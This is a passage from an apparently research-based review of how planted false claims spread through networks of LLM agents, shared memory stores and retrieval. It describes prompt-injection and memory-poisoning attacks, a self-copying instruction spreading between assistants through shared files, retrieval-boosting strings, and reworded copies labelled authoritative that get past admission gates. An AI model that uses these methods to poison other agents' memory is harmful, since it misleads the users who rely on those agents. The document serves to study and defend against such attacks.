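| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error that Xie and colleagues report. The errors are small, but the test was easy. Many rising curves would fit such data, because each fit adjusted two numbers to match four averaged points, and the calculation started every agent at the level observed in the first round.

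The fitted β falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the fully connected group. If β measured only how easily an agent picks up the codeword, it should hardly depend on the network. Perhaps each message has less effect when an agent reads four at once. Consistent with this, the product βρ is similar in the star (1.34) and the fully connected group (1.48), although two fitted values are too few to establish a rule.

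The test also provides little evidence about the threshold. The fitted δ is almost zero everywhere, meaning agents hardly ever dropped the codeword, so any network with two-way links would be above the threshold. In the one-way chain, nothing an agent sends can return to it, so ρ is 0 and the formula predicts no lasting growth. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents, because a claim can travel the length of a short chain by passing each agent once. The eigenvalue describes repeated circulation, which this kind of spread doesn't require. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

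They also fitted the equation to logs from attacks on six agent frameworks, which are software packages for organising agents into teams. In each attack, a single injected message introduced a false claim, such as a wrong data source, into a team's work, often along with instructions. The mean squared error averaged 0.029, so the curve was typically off by about 17 percentage points. LangGraph and CrewAI were both arranged as stars, but in the fitted runs the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time in LangGraph and only 42.2% of the time in CrewAI. Both stars have the same eigenvalue, so the difference must come from how the software and its agents handle messages.

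In both star frameworks, a false statement spread much further from the center than from the edge. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions. The notice reached every agent when it started with the central manager, but only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started with an outer worker.

The model predicts the direction of this effect but underestimates its size. In a four-agent star, it predicts that early growth from a claim planted at the centre will be √3, or about 1.7, times the growth from one planted at an outer agent. The observed ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. One likely reason is that a manager gives orders to its workers but can ignore what they report, whereas the model uses the same β in both directions.

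### More links and more readers

Adding a link between agents can spread a claim faster by exposing more agents to it or by making each exposed agent more likely to accept it. Niu and colleagues separated these two effects in a test with six instances of xAI's grok-4.3. Using 36 invented questions, they planted a false answer in a ring (two neighbours per agent), a denser network (four) and a fully connected group (five).

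| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours persuaded directly | Share of exposed neighbours persuaded | Honest agents eventually persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The last column uses only the 12 questions on which the researchers let the spread run to its end. Extra links exposed more agents to the claim but did not change how likely each agent was to accept it. Final reach stopped rising at four neighbours per agent because the claim was already reaching every agent that could be persuaded.

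The experiment fixed which agents could be persuaded by giving each agent its own source with a stated reliability and giving the false report a reliability of 80%. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 switched when its own source was less reliable than the report and kept its answer when its source was more reliable. The results therefore confirm how exposure works under a fixed rule, but they don't measure how readily grok-4.3 accepts false claims in ordinary conversation, where several neighbours repeating a claim might persuade an agent that one neighbour could not.

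Niu and colleagues also show that the effect of network density on risk depends on an assumption about attention. If every link carries the same influence, more links lead to more spread. If each sender instead has a fixed total influence that it divides among its readers, their threshold quantity is the same for every network, regardless of density. A sender with ten readers then reaches twice as many agents as one with five, but persuades each of them half as often.

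Removing links also makes it harder for agents to correct each other. Niu and colleagues modelled 32 agents that each start with a 65% chance of being right and take a majority vote with their neighbours. They calculated that an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With the link strength they chose, a false claim would start to grow at 25 neighbours if a third of exposed agents adopted it. If two thirds did, every network that met the 90% target would also let the claim grow. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is optimistic for copies of one model.

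### Uneven spread

Averages also hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured these differences for a self-copying instruction that spread between personal assistants through files their users shared. The instruction should spread further than a plain claim because an outside service restored its wording in new files. The timing and distribution of its spread are still informative because the assistants were connected only through ordinary documents.

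In simulations with 30 assistants, each one infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, called the reproduction number in epidemiology, later fell below 1 as the simulations ran out of uninfected assistants. In a separate set of smaller simulations, 90% of transmissions from one assistant to the next took at most three time steps.

The basic model predicts exponential growth at the start, but the number of infected assistants grew almost linearly, by about one every two time steps. An assistant that read an infected file usually adopted its content (69% to 100% of the time, depending on the language model), but only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were infected. The pace of spread depended more on which assistants opened which files than on how readily they adopted the content.

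Transmission was also concentrated. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. A single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, and the chains that began with it accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in that run. An equation with one value of β for every agent cannot reproduce this pattern, and it does not represent a file that continues to infect readers long after its author wrote it.

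### Network shape when agents share a store

Yu and colleagues gave their agents a message network and a simulated web that all of them could search. They tested a fully connected group, a binary tree with the planting agent at the root, and a network of two communities with the planting agent in one of them. Under the basic model, a false claim would spread fastest in the fully connected group.

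Instead, the claims spread faster in the two communities than in the fully connected group. Yu and colleagues measured speed by finding, for each claim, the last round, from round 2 on, in which any honest agent switched to "accept". Among the Qwen models, this averaged 3.73 in the two communities and 5.07 in the fully connected group. The two communities were also faster in the Llama and proprietary families.

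This measure shows when a group settles, not when the claim first reaches it. An agent that accepts in round 1, becomes uncertain in round 4 and accepts again in round 5 counts as 5. The averages also leave out claims for which no agent switched after round 1. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which delays their final decision. The basic model lacks this effect because a neighbour that rejects the claim has no influence. A better model would let rejections lower β or raise δ.

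Final reach hardly differed between the networks for most models. With Qwen3-8B it was 84.4% in the fully connected group, 85.6% in the tree and 85.1% in the two communities. The simulated web offers a plausible explanation, which a small change to the model makes clear. Let σ be the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round after searching the store. The adoption chance becomes

1 − (1 − σ) ∏ⱼ (1 − β *aᵢⱼ* *sⱼ*)

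The new factor doesn't contain the contact matrix, since every agent searches the same store. The store acts like a planting agent that is linked to everyone and never drops the claim. With σ at 0.8 and β and δ again at 0.2 and 0.5, six honest agents settle at about 64% if they are fully connected and 63% if they are connected in a line. Without the store, the figures were 41% and zero.

The channel comparison with Qwen3-8B fits this explanation, since web search had a far larger effect than conversation. But Yu and colleagues switched the channels on and off only in the fully connected group. A direct test would be to run all three networks without the web and compare their final reach.

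Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as its acceptance fell from 47.2% in the fully connected group to 38.9% in the tree and 33.7% in the two communities. Articles alone may persuade this model less, which would make its acceptance depend more on the messages. However, Claude Sonnet 5 was at least as cautious overall and showed almost no difference between the networks (34.0%, 35.7% and 35.5%), so caution alone doesn't explain the drop.

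### Networks without a store

In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested agents that had only private memories and talked only in pairs. One agent tried to spread false answers, for example about which restaurant in a town is best. In each conversation, one agent asked a question, the other answered from its memory, and the first stored the answer. The false statement was easier to retrieve because the attackers had added a string of text to it.

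Network shape mattered much more in this experiment. The researchers ran 20 Llama 3 8B agents for 150 rounds, and nearly all of the agents started with correct information. The share of false answers peaked at 66.3% in the fully connected group, 11.6% in the line and 10.5% in the star. In the line and the star, it stopped rising after about 40 rounds.

The peak also fell as fully connected groups grew, from 100% with 6 agents to 66.3% with 20 and 25.9% with 100. By contrast, Gu and colleagues' image reached a million agents in about 30 rounds, even though both experiments used pairwise conversations. In the later study, agents passed on answers in their own words, and the false statement weakened as it spread.

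### When retelling changes the claim

Men and colleagues measured this weakening separately. They had a model answer a question from the false statement, used its answer as the source text for the next answer, and repeated this for six steps. At each step they tracked how well the text matched the question, which determines whether an agent will retrieve it, and how often it led to a false answer. The text had lost its retrieval advantage by the third step. Its tendency to mislead declined more slowly, and after six steps it still led to false answers more often than unrelated text did.

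Much of this loss occurs because models drop the added string when they rephrase the statement. A plain claim, such as that the Tarnwick 40 removes lead, has no such string and may last longer. But the result shows that β can depend on how often agents have retold a claim. If each teller persuades two agents at the first retelling, one at the second and half an agent on average at the third, the claim soon stops spreading, even in a network where it would reach everyone if β stayed constant.

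Retelling can also alter what a text says. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten real news articles through chains of 30 rewrites by GPT-4o. For each rewrite, GPT-4o took on one of 21 roles, such as a medical expert, a young parent or a politically biased reader. After each rewrite, another model checked how many of ten facts from the original article it could still recover.

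Of the chains that mixed roles, 85.2% lost more than three of the ten facts on average over the 30 steps, a level Maurya and colleagues label "propaganda". Only 31% of the chains with a single role reached that level. Agents in the roles of medical expert, investigative journalist and neutral news agency preserved most facts. In the worst single-role chains, the number of lost facts rose steeply between about the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high.

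The label overstates what was measured, because the score treats omitted facts the same as falsified ones. A short summary could score badly without containing a false sentence. The roles also encouraged slanted rewriting, and the articles were much longer than a typical planted claim. A one-sentence claim may survive better than one of many details in a news story, but this study didn't test that. Its results do suggest that agents many steps from the source may hold a different claim from the one planted, for example that a filter "improves water quality" rather than that it removes lead.

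The experiments behind the simpler models mostly excluded such changes. Xie and colleagues counted only exact copies of their codeword. Yu and colleagues had agents judge the original sentence in every round, so the wording they judged stayed the same even if they paraphrased it in their messages. A shared store has a similar effect outside the laboratory, because an agent that searches it can find the planting agent's article in its original words, whereas the last agent in a long chain of conversations hears a version that many others have reworded.

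## How a false claim is written into memory

When an agent receives a false claim, the agent or a separate memory program usually saves a condensed version of it. If that version is meant for a shared store, it may also have to pass an admission rule. Both steps can make the claim look better supported than it was.

### From a remark to a stored fact

A summary of a remark can keep the claim but drop who made it and how sure that person was. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) tested Mem0, a program that extracts facts from conversations and stores them for agents. When Mem0 received the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", it stored a flat statement that Alice had become an administrator around late July or early August 2026. It left out that this was a rumour and added a date that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Mem0 stored eight statements from ten such remarks,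 and Kwon's automated checker flagged five of the eight for losing this kind of information. About a quarter of the checker's flags on real output are false alarms.

The hedges disappear because the program rewrites the message. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested three stores and found that Mem0 and a similar program, LangMem, turned all five versions of a hedged remark into confident statements. The third store saved each message word for word and kept the hedges.

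Agents act on this difference in wording. Kwon gave five models a false note about Alice's access rights and had them decide on a series of requests, most of which went beyond her real rights. When the note flatly called her an administrator, every model wrongly granted access in 81% of all requests. When it began with "rumor has it", four models never made this mistake and GPT-4o-mini made it in 40% of requests. Naming a source had much less effect. Attributing the claim to a user clearly lowered the rate in only one model, and citing an invented "system of record" left it at 81% in all five. Four of the five models also treated "reportedly" like a flat statement.

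In the same study, instructing the extraction model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty cut wrong decisions from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently. This helps with rumours and outdated facts, but an agent planting a false claim can state it confidently, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, which leaves no uncertainty for the summary to preserve.

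How often summaries lose a speaker's uncertainty depends on the material. In *FACTWASH*, this loss accounted for 11 of 20 bad entries drawn from conversations full of hearsay, but 2 of 29 drawn from business email. The other 27 bad email entries contained wrong, invented or wrongly inferred claims. One stated that two people worked together in logistics, when the email had only asked them whether the logistics department could build a report. One person labelled the email entries and agreed with their own earlier labels 70% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the email results show that a memory program can create false claims that nobody planted.

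A note's format affects whether its uncertainty survives summarization. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the source and certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside. A model then compressed eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30.3% of the notes with fields and 14.4% of those with asides. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the aside longer didn't help. Even Sonnet with labelled fields lost the uncertainty in over 40% of cases, though some of those summaries dropped the whole claim, which does no harm if the claim is false.

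If a stored summary linked to the original record, an agent could check what the summary left out. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In one example, the stored rule contradicted the run it came from, so an agent with access to that run could have caught the error.

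### False details in an agent's own summary

These tests started from single remarks, but Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied what an agent records after a whole group has argued for something false. Their benchmark, MANBENCH (ICLR 2026), is named after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

MANBENCH has 4,838 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, a language model picks the most plausible wrong answer and writes comments supporting it. The tested agent reads these as comments from other participants, but they are scripted, so the participants never respond to the agent.

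One of the five protocols is a baseline in which the agent answers alone. The other four combine two kinds of group with two memory settings. In a generic group, every speaker argues for the wrong answer. In a role-based group, one speaker proposes the wrong answer, one adds details, one agrees, one poses as an expert, and one expresses doubt before giving in. In the short-term setting, the agent answers with the conversation still in its context. In the long-term setting, it first writes a summary of what it remembers and thinks, then answers a new prompt that contains the summary instead of the conversation.

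The main measure is the reality shift rate:

σ = (questions answered correctly alone but wrongly after the conversation) / (questions answered correctly alone)

If an agent working alone gets 80 questions right and then gets 20 of those wrong, σ is 25%. The table shows σ for the generic group, as percentages.

| Model | Conversation in view | Own summary only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
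| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3 | 21.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 85.1 |

Twelve of the 13 models did better with their own summary than with the conversation, but most still repeated many false answers. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse with its summary, so summarising strengthened the false claim for this model.

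The general improvement more likely comes from written reasoning than from memory decay, the explanation Xu and colleagues give. The agent can reason in writing when it summarises, whereas the short-term prompt allows only an answer. The long-term setting also involves no waiting and no competing memories, and forgetting the conversation could not explain why GPT-5 made fewer errors after summarising (13.6%) than when asked alone (17.6%).

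The summaries for one question, about how many tails humans have, show how a claim loses its source. After the generic conversation, the agent dismissed the talk of three tails as speculation in its summary and answered "none". After the role-based conversation, it wrote that "the collective expert testimony and embryological evidence strongly support this interpretation" and answered "three". The expert testimony was five scripted comments, but an agent that sees only the summary cannot find out where it came from.

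When models could still see the conversation, the role-based group misled nine of the 13 more often than the generic group did, raising Claude 4 Sonnet's shift rate from 15.5% to 35.2%. The published results for role-based groups in the long-term setting are inconsistent. GPT-5 is reported to have a shift rate of 1.67% and an error rate of 39.33%, but its baseline error rate was 17.63%, so a shift rate that low could raise it to at most about 19%. The results for several other models have the same problem, so they can't show how well role-based falsehoods persist.

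Knowing a subject well gave only partial protection. Averaged over the models, agents answering alone got 9.4% of general-knowledge questions wrong, but a generic group changed 48.1% of their correct answers, and 23.9% were still wrong with the summary. For specialised subjects, the corresponding rates were 59.4% and 49.7%.

Xu and colleagues also tried to make agents more resistant. Telling GPT-4o to settle on its own answer before considering the others' comments cut its shift rate from 46.0% to 17.8% in the generic short-term protocol. This works for questions the model can answer correctly on its own, but it can't help with an invented product. Training Llama only on examples of resisting false claims made it resist too much, and it gave up 38.5% of its correct answers even when the group supported them. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that rate to 1.1% and kept most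 of the resistance.

### How one source comes to look like three witnesses

When several agents write to the same store, each may save its own version of a claim. Suppose the store in the invented hiking example contains these entries:

| Entry | Writer | Where the writer got it |
|---|---|---|
| The Tarnwick 40 removes lead from stream water. | A | Made it up |
| Lead is among the contaminants that the Tarnwick 40 filters out. | B | A's entry |
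| Near old mines, take a Tarnwick 40, because it gets rid of lead. | C | B's entry |

The third column records each entry's lineage, meaning where the writer got the claim. Most stores keep only the first two columns, so agent D sees three writers agreeing in different words and cannot tell whether they all relied on the same source.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, call this a false majority. Their method estimates how many independent sources lie behind a set of entries. It assigns each entry to one or more possible sources and gives each source *j* a presence *eⱼ* equal to its strongest assignment, so further copies add nothing. Dividing each presence by their total gives shares *pⱼ*, and the effective number of sources is

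*N* = (Σⱼ *pⱼ*^α)^(1/(1 − α))

where α sets how much weight the larger shares get. If all three Tarnwick entries clearly belong to one source, *N* is 1. Suppose instead that the method assigns C's entry 75% to A's source and 25% to a separate one. The presences are then 1 and 0.25, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and with α = 2 the result is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5 sources. The method can also follow recorded links from an entry to its parent, but only if the store has kept them.

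Systems can try to apply the same idea before storing anything. In a simulation in *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), a rule that promoted repeated claims was wrong in 59.7% of its promotions. A rule that grouped related observations and looked for counterevidence was wrong in 4.0%, and sent 15.1% of candidates to human review. But when people examined 133 real candidate memories from coding agents, they judged none safe to store automatically. An automatic check had approved 11 of them, but all 11 were useless or misleading, such as standard program output that looked like a successful test.

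### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark (September 2026) to follow a false claim through a running team of agents after it is admitted to memory, which neither earlier study did. In its live part, six agents work for six rounds with a shared store. In each round, some agents receive short source documents, and every agent can see the statements already in the store. The agents then propose one-sentence claims and list the documents or stored statements they rely on. An admission policy decides whether each claim enters the store.

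The scenarios are fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true. They also decide in advance which documents copy which others, but don't give the policy this information. In one scenario, one agent reads in a round 2 document that a county board appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while a second agent reads in another document that the board appointed Maro Dain. In round 4, a third agent receives an official record confirming Kyle's appointment. No agent lies in these scenarios, since the false claim comes from a document that an honest agent reads.

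The store logs every read and write. At the end, a separate reader answers a question about the disputed fact using only the statements in the store. It must reply "unknown" if the store doesn't contain an answer. The researchers ran 100 configurations with each of four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5), using the same model for the agents and the reader.

They compared several types of policy:

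- **Share all** admits every proposal.
- **Majority vote** admits a claim if at least one cited source supports it and no visible evidence contradicts it. If contradictions outnumber supporting sources, the claim stays private.
- **Independence vote** merges near-identical sources and then requires at least two separate ones.
- **Source-type gate** admits a claim if it has recent support from a source labelled authoritative, such as an official register, and no contradiction.
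- **Model as judge** shows a language model the claim, its sources and the current store, and asks it to decide.

The table gives the range across the four models, in percent. The last column counts only scenarios that include a true answer.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gives false answer | Reader gives true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 100 | 100 | 32–47 | 65–77 |
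| Majority vote | 11–100 | 10–96 | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| Model as judge | 33–100 | 32–100 | 19–45 | 40–78 |
| Independence vote | 12–31 | 5–13 | 11–18 | 17 |
| Source-type gate | 12–16 | 13–48 | 6–9 | 58–65 |

Even under share all, a false claim ended up in the store in only 50% to 63% of configurations, so the reader could hardly give false answers more often than that.

Majority vote fails because agents cite the evidence for a claim and leave out the evidence against it. It admitted every false claim into memory with Qwen and rejected 89% of them with Llama, but mostly because Llama kept repeating claims without citing anything. One admitted copy is enough to mislead a reader, and with Llama the reader still gave a false answer in 45% of configurations.

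The independence vote keeps out many false claims but loses even more of the true ones, because a true claim often has only one source at first. The reader then finds the true answer in 17% of the scenarios that have one. Two related policies gave almost the same results. One of them is a rule from Qi and colleagues that sends all related evidence to review.

As judges, Qwen and Gemma admitted nearly everything. Llama and Claude Opus 5 roughly halved the reader's exposure to false claims, but they also refused more than half of the true ones. Llama's reader still gave 78% true answers, because Llama proposed the same true claims many times and each had to be admitted only once.

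Only the source-type gate kept false answers below 10% while still letting the reader find most of the true ones. Li and colleagues report 6% to 9% false answers with this gate, compared with 22% to 47% under the other policies where the reader still answered. The second range excludes Claude Opus 5 judging its own team, where the reader gave false answers 19% of the time and true answers only 40% of the time.

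The benchmark's second part tests policies on fixed sets of evidence, without running any agents. The correct action is to admit a claim only if at least two independent sources support it. Two simple statistical models trained on such examples chose the correct action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written rule. Better policies may therefore be possible, but the trained models needed all the evidence for an episode at once, whereas a live policy has to decide on each claim as it arrives.

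### Rewording and false labels

The gate's good results depend on the labels being accurate. In most of the scenarios, the official record supports the true claim, so the label alone identifies the true claim. Li and colleagues tested what happens without this advantage by giving one agent a false document and a copy of it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the reader then gave the false answer.

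| Policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Model as judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Independence vote | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Source-type gate | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The independence vote detects exact copies, but a reworded copy falls below its similarity threshold and counts as a second source. The gate disregards both kinds of copy as long as they are labelled "web text". When the reworded copy is labelled as an official register, false answers rise from 0% to 70%. Each figure comes from only 40 configurations, but the increase is far too large to be noise.

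A policy can compare meanings instead of words. When Li and colleagues used a model to decide whether two sources stated the same thing, false answers fell to about 10% for reworded copies and 15% for those labelled authoritative. They tested this version only with Qwen and Claude Opus 5.

### Why copy detection cannot establish truth

Li and colleagues also tested the independence vote with perfect information about which documents were copies, which no real policy has. In these tests, it rejected every copied claim, true or false. When the second source was independent, it admitted 95% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones.

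Copy detection counts the independent sources for a claim, but readers can't tell from the count alone whether the claim is true. A true claim may have only one source, as when three reviews repeat the same careful laboratory test, and a false claim may have two if two people separately make the same mistake.

In ordinary life, agreement between two independent sources is useful evidence, because people who make mistakes rarely invent the same detail. The benchmark is harsher than that because it supplies an independent source that agrees with the false claim. This resembles an attack in which someone plants two separately worded documents with no recorded link between them, so the lineage record shows two sources even though one person wrote both.

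### Mem0 and A-MemGuard in the benchmark

Li and colleagues also tested two published systems, starting with Mem0, which merges new statements with similar ones it already holds. They used it as the shared store and admitted every claim. Mem0 absorbed 67% of the admitted statements with Gemma and 86% with Llama, mostly by merging repeated false claims into false entries already in the store. This left fewer duplicates, but the reader still gave false answers in 32% to 51% of configurations, about as often as with an ordinary store. Adding the source-type gate in front of Mem0 reduced false answers to between 6% and 9%, the same as the gate alone.

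A-MemGuard is a defence against false entries in agent memory. Its consistency check compares a proposed claim with its cited sources and the five most similar statements in memory. The check rejected 18% of false claims with Llama, 1% with Gemma and none with Qwen or Claude Opus 5. The false claims passed because their cited sources supported them. With Claude Opus 5, the check also withheld about a third of the true claims.

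### What a reader does with an admitted claim

When the store held a single false claim and no true claim to compete with it, the reader gave the false answer 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, across 553 tests. Part of the reason is that the reader's instructions describe the store as a set of vetted beliefs and tell it to use nothing else. The reader also followed these instructions when the policy had admitted nothing, answering "unknown" in all 1,551 of those tests. The high rate therefore shows that a reader with these instructions adds no check of its own, so whether it repeats a false claim depends on what the admission policy lets in.

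A competing true claim did much to protect the reader from the false one. In 160 tests with one false and one true entry, the reader gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers 29% of the time. The models differed much more here than without a competing claim. Qwen mentioned the false answer in 60% of these tests and Claude Opus 5 in 16%. The protection also seemed to weaken as false entries accumulated. With three or more false entries beside one true entry, the reader gave only the false answer 42% of the time, though there were only 24 such tests.

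All of these mixed cases came from scenarios like the one about the county board, in which an official record later confirms the truth. Other kinds of disagreement might turn out differently. Still, the result shows that an admission policy strict enough to reject most true claims, as the independence vote does, also keeps out statements that could have stopped a reader from repeating a false one.

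## How a stored claim is retrieved and used again

A stored false claim affects an agent's answer only if a search copies it into the agent's context and the agent relies on it. Search programs pick texts by how closely they resemble the question, not by whether they are true. A text that states a false claim in the question's own words can therefore rank above a true text that covers the subject more generally.

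### How a search ranks stored texts

A common method called BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the question. Each shared word *w* adds

IDF(*w*) × *f*(*c* + 1) / [*f* + *c*(1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*L*ₐ)]

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the text, *L* is the text's length, *L*ₐ is the average length in the store, and *c* and *b* are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(*w*) gives rare words more weight. If *n* of the store's *N* texts contain the word, a usual version is ln[(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 0.5)]. In a text of average length, the second factor is 1 for a word that occurs once and about 1.6 for a word that occurs three times, so repetition helps less and less.

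Suppose a hiker asks "What removes lead from stream water?" and the library holds 100 short texts. One is the planted review, "The Tarnwick 40 removes lead from stream water." Another is true but general, "Most pocket filters leave metals in stream water." Both are eight words long, the average for the library. The search ignores common words such as "what" and "from".

| Word in the question | Texts containing it | Points for planted review | Points for general text |
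|---|---|---|---|
| removes | 20 | 1.6 | 0 |
| lead | 5 | 2.9 | 0 |
| stream | 30 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| water | 50 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | | **6.4** | **1.9** |

The general text would help the hiker more, but it contains "metals" where the question has "lead". The gap in scores widens if the question names the product. If three of the 100 texts contain "Tarnwick", that word adds 3.4 points to the review and nothing to the general text. An invented name is always rare at first, so matching it adds a lot to a text's score.

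The other common method compares meanings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The program then computes the cosine of the angle between the question's list **q** and the text's list **d**:

cos(**q**, **d**) = **q** · **d** / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The closer the result is to 1, the better the match. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple labels, but a simplified example can use three, standing for removing lead, stream water and filters in general. If the question is (3, 2, 0), the planted review is (3, 2, 1) and the general text is (1, 2, 3), the review scores 13/(√13 × √14), or about 0.96, and the general text scores 7/(√13 × √14), or about 0.52. An embedding can reflect the fact that lead is a metal, but the review still matches the question more closely.

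If the search returns only the best match (*k* = 1), the model receives only the review. With *k* = 2, it receives both texts and may detect the conflict. The search returns *k* texts, however poorly they match, unless the developer sets a minimum score.

The same thing happened in the wristband trial by Yu and colleagues. In round 1, the honest agent's search listed the planting agent's article first, above genuine pages about two other Xiaomi wristbands. When a page was too long to display in full, the program showed the excerpt with the highest BM25 score, so the honest agent read the part of the article that most resembled the claim.

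### Changing the search or adding results

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a different search method would protect the agents. They replaced BM25 with four embedding models, and then with four hybrids that merged BM25's ranking with an embedding model's. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate stayed between 82.7% and 84.4% throughout. No genuine page mentioned the invented thing, so any working search method would find the planted articles. The search method might matter more if the store also contained a denial.

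In another test, the model answered using only ten search results, without discussion or memory, and the researchers varied how many of the results were false. With one false document among the ten, the model accepted 88.1% of the false claims, compared with 4.1% with no documents. With five or more false documents, it accepted at least 98.0%. The nine genuine documents gave little protection because none of them contradicted the false claim.

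A planted claim can also affect answers to questions that don't repeat it. For 260 of the claims, Yu and colleagues asked each honest agent for three recommendations after the trial, such as which members of a pop group to follow. When agents relied on what they had read during the trial, they included the invented name in 15.3% of answers with Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate among the ten models, and 75.8% with Qwen3-32B, the highest. When the agents searched again with the new question, the rate fell slightly for every model, to between 13.1% and 72.6%, possibly because the new question resembled the planted articles less than the claim had. Agents that included the invented name put it first 65% to 92% of the time, compared with the one third expected if the order were random.

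### Answers drawn from stored chats

AgentPoison and PoisonedRAG, both from 2024, had already shown that false entries in an agent's memory or a searchable collection can change later answers. That year, Ju and colleagues used chats among five agents, including the altered one, to test whether ordinary conversation records could have the same effect.

After three rounds, the researchers cut each chat into 15 slices, one for each agent in each round, and indexed the slices by embedding. Honest agents then answered questions using only the *k* best-matching slices. The table shows the percentage of the time they gave the false answer on CounterFact, a set of questions about recorded facts. The second column gives the rate for honest agents during the chat.

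| Model | Asked alone | After three rounds of chat | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.5 | 42.3 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0 | 50.9 | 38.5 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 50.7 |

Ten slices of the stored chats misled agents about as often as the live conversation had. Vicuna and Gemma gave clearly more false answers with more slices, while a single slice was enough for Llama. Retrieval also made correct answers less common. Vicuna answered correctly 50.5% of the time when asked alone, but at most 28.5% of the time with the slices.

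The effect was much weaker for toxic claims, which GPT-4 had written to be harmful, such as the claim that the baseball player Kenny Lofton is a beggar. Agents gave the toxic answer in 2.1% to 22.9% of cases, depending on the model, the question set and *k*. Honest agents had adopted only about 10% to 18% of the toxic claims during the chats, so fewer of the stored messages would have supported them, which may partly explain the weaker effect.

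The paper gives two sizes for the store. Its description of the setup has 800 chats in the store and 200 samples for testing, but its results section refers to 1,000 stored chats, exactly one of them about the claim in question. The second description fits the results better, because retrieval could hardly have produced the specific false answers for the 200 test claims if those claims were absent from the store. Either way, the search had to find a few relevant slices among at least 12,000, and it evidently did so often.

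### Written, retrieved and used

A claim can fail to resurface because the memory program never saved it, because the search didn't return it, or because the agent read it and ignored it. The chance that it does resurface is

P(resurfaces) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose 100 agents read the Tarnwick claim and 60 of them save it. When a hiker later asks about lead, the search returns the claim for 45 of those 60 agents, and 27 of the 45 repeat it. The rates are 60%, 75% and 60%, and their product is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.27, or 27 agents in 100.

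Multiplying the success rates of successive steps is valid only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous step. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* that searches returned planted texts 93.1% of the time when the store held the original wording, but only 77.9% of the time after a memory program had rewritten them. Using the 93.1% rate would overstate the risk in a system that rewrites what it saves.

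Three studies from 2026 measured these steps in single agents with long-term memory. They mostly planted instructions or false information about the user, so their rates are only a rough guide for factual claims.

### The same model in two agent programs

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test cases and ran it on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent came across the planted content in material such as a web page, email or file while doing an ordinary task. A judging model then checked whether the agent's memory contained the content or a paraphrase of it. In a later session, the researchers asked a related question and checked whether the response reflected the stored entry. The share of responses that did measures retrieval and use together, and it covers only cases in which the agent had saved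 the content.

One of the benchmark's six categories is similar to planted claims. It covers false information presented as ordinary knowledge, with no command to remember it. An example is a document that describes a fraudulent login page as part of a network's standard procedure.

| Agent program | Written | Retrieved and used, if written | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
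| HERMES | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |

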